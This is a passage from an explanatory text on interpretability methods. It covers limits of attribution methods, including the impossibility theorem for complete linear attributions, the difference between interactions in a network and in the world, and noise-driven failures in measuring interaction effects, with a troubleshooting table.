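Human judgement is more useful for choosing what to test. An interaction that an expert finds absurd is a good candidate for the next edit.

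### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a method that passes all these tests has limits. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are linear and complete, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. "Complete" means the same as "efficient", that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. If the possible models form a moderately rich class, as neural networks easily do, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring certain kinds of model behaviour.

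One such question is whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. Take two functions of a single input, explained at x = 1 with baseline 0:

- g(x) = x
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75, and 3 − 2x above that

Both g and h equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1. But near x = 1, a small increase in x raises g and lowers h, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the increase would raise or lower the output.

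The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores of attribution methods that have both properties. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but methods with both properties exist. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for some trained networks.

Adding interaction terms doesn't remove the limit. The functions g and h each have only one input, so they have no interactions. If we added the same function of a second input to both, all their interaction effects would be 0, so those effects couldn't distinguish the two functions. Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples are also sums of functions of single units.

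Interaction terms help predict what happens when units are removed. In the running example, the Shapley value of c is 0, although removing c raises the score by 1. A complete list of interaction effects would reveal this because it determines v(S) for every set of units, but a shortened list may miss it. With three units, for example, v(∅) and the terms for single units and pairs make seven numbers, which cannot determine eight arbitrary outputs.

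Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly for that task, which can outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a small change to an input raises the output, one can make the change and run the network. One can apply the same advice to interactions by measuring the second difference between a target input and a suspected partner.

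### Interactions in the network and in the world

All the tests so far concern interactions in the network. The network can have an interaction that doesn't exist in the world, or lack one that does, especially when inputs are correlated.

Suppose two drugs raise the level of an enzyme only when taken together, and a high level predicts liver damage. If a network receives both prescriptions and the enzyme level, it may use only the enzyme level. The drugs then don't interact in the network, even though they do in the patient. Conversely, a network might compute x₁x₂ from two inputs that always have the same value in the data, even though only the first affects the outcome. Masking would correctly find an interaction in the network, but it would be wrong to conclude that the inputs also interact in their effect on the outcome.

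Measurement can also create interactions. Suppose a sensor should report +1 or −1, but its wiring is reversed at random half the time, which flips the sign. The network receives the reading and the state of the wiring, and multiplies them to recover the correct value. Neither input alone carries any information about that value, so the network needs both, even though the wiring doesn't affect what the sensor measures.

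The wiring resembles a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical association with the target but helps the model correct another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and treats this as a fault. That is right if the purpose is to discover which variables are related to a disease. But an explanation of what the network uses should include the suppressor, since the predictions would get worse without it.

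Claims about the world need evidence from outside the network. In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment, the mutations near the start site that changed predictions most were at positions −3 and +4, which biologists already knew to be the most influential there. Tseng and colleagues' network recovered a known rule about a combination: the two halves of the binding site for a protein called REST lie either next to each other or about 9 to 14 bases apart. For a new interaction, the evidence would be an experiment that changes each element separately and then both together. Finding the interaction again in ten networks trained on the same data doesn't replace the experiment, because all ten can learn the same misleading correlation.

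### Common failures

Noise causes many spurious interactions among large sets of units, because errors accumulate in the alternating sums. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the measured interaction among k units has an error with standard deviation 2^(k/2)σ. With σ = 0.05, that is 0.1 for a pair, 0.4 for six units and 1.6 for ten. A single threshold for all sets therefore admits far too many large sets. Kang and colleagues say this amplification is why an earlier algorithm that searched directly for AND effects failed in practice.

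When outputs vary from run to run, for instance because the baseline is a random sample, the analyst can estimate σ by repeating a few masks and then set a threshold for each set size. But ten units have 1,023 interaction effects, and about 50 would exceed two standard deviations by chance if the errors are roughly normal. If the network always returns the same output for the same mask, the analyst can change the baseline slightly to see which effects are fragile.

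| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Effects change sign with the baseline | The baselines define different questions; a unit already has its baseline value; masked inputs are unlike the training data | Compare v(∅) for both baselines; prefer a replacement that is natural for the data; report both results |
| Strong effects among many units, with signs that alternate with set size | The output flattens out (saturation) | Plot the average score against the number of units kept; use logits; correct for the curve, but take own effects from the uncorrected scores |
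| Effects grow with set size and change between repeats | Alternating sums amplify noise, with up to 2ᵏ terms for k units | Average repeated runs; set thresholds by set size; limit the order; estimate Fourier coefficients instead |
| Hundreds of effects, none dominant | AND effects describing an OR; a baseline between two natural values; noise; units that are too small; a network that really combines many inputs | Try OR effects, another baseline and larger units; if the result stays dense, report that |
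| High R² but wrong second differences | Single-unit effects dominate the variance | Test held-out second differences |
| Different interactions after retraining | Correlated inputs; several equally accurate solutions | Measure the same second differences in each network; limit the claim to one network |
| Editing out a claimed partner changes nothing | A third unit acts as a backup; the method found a shared pathway, not an interaction | Remove the backup as well; measure the second difference with and without it |
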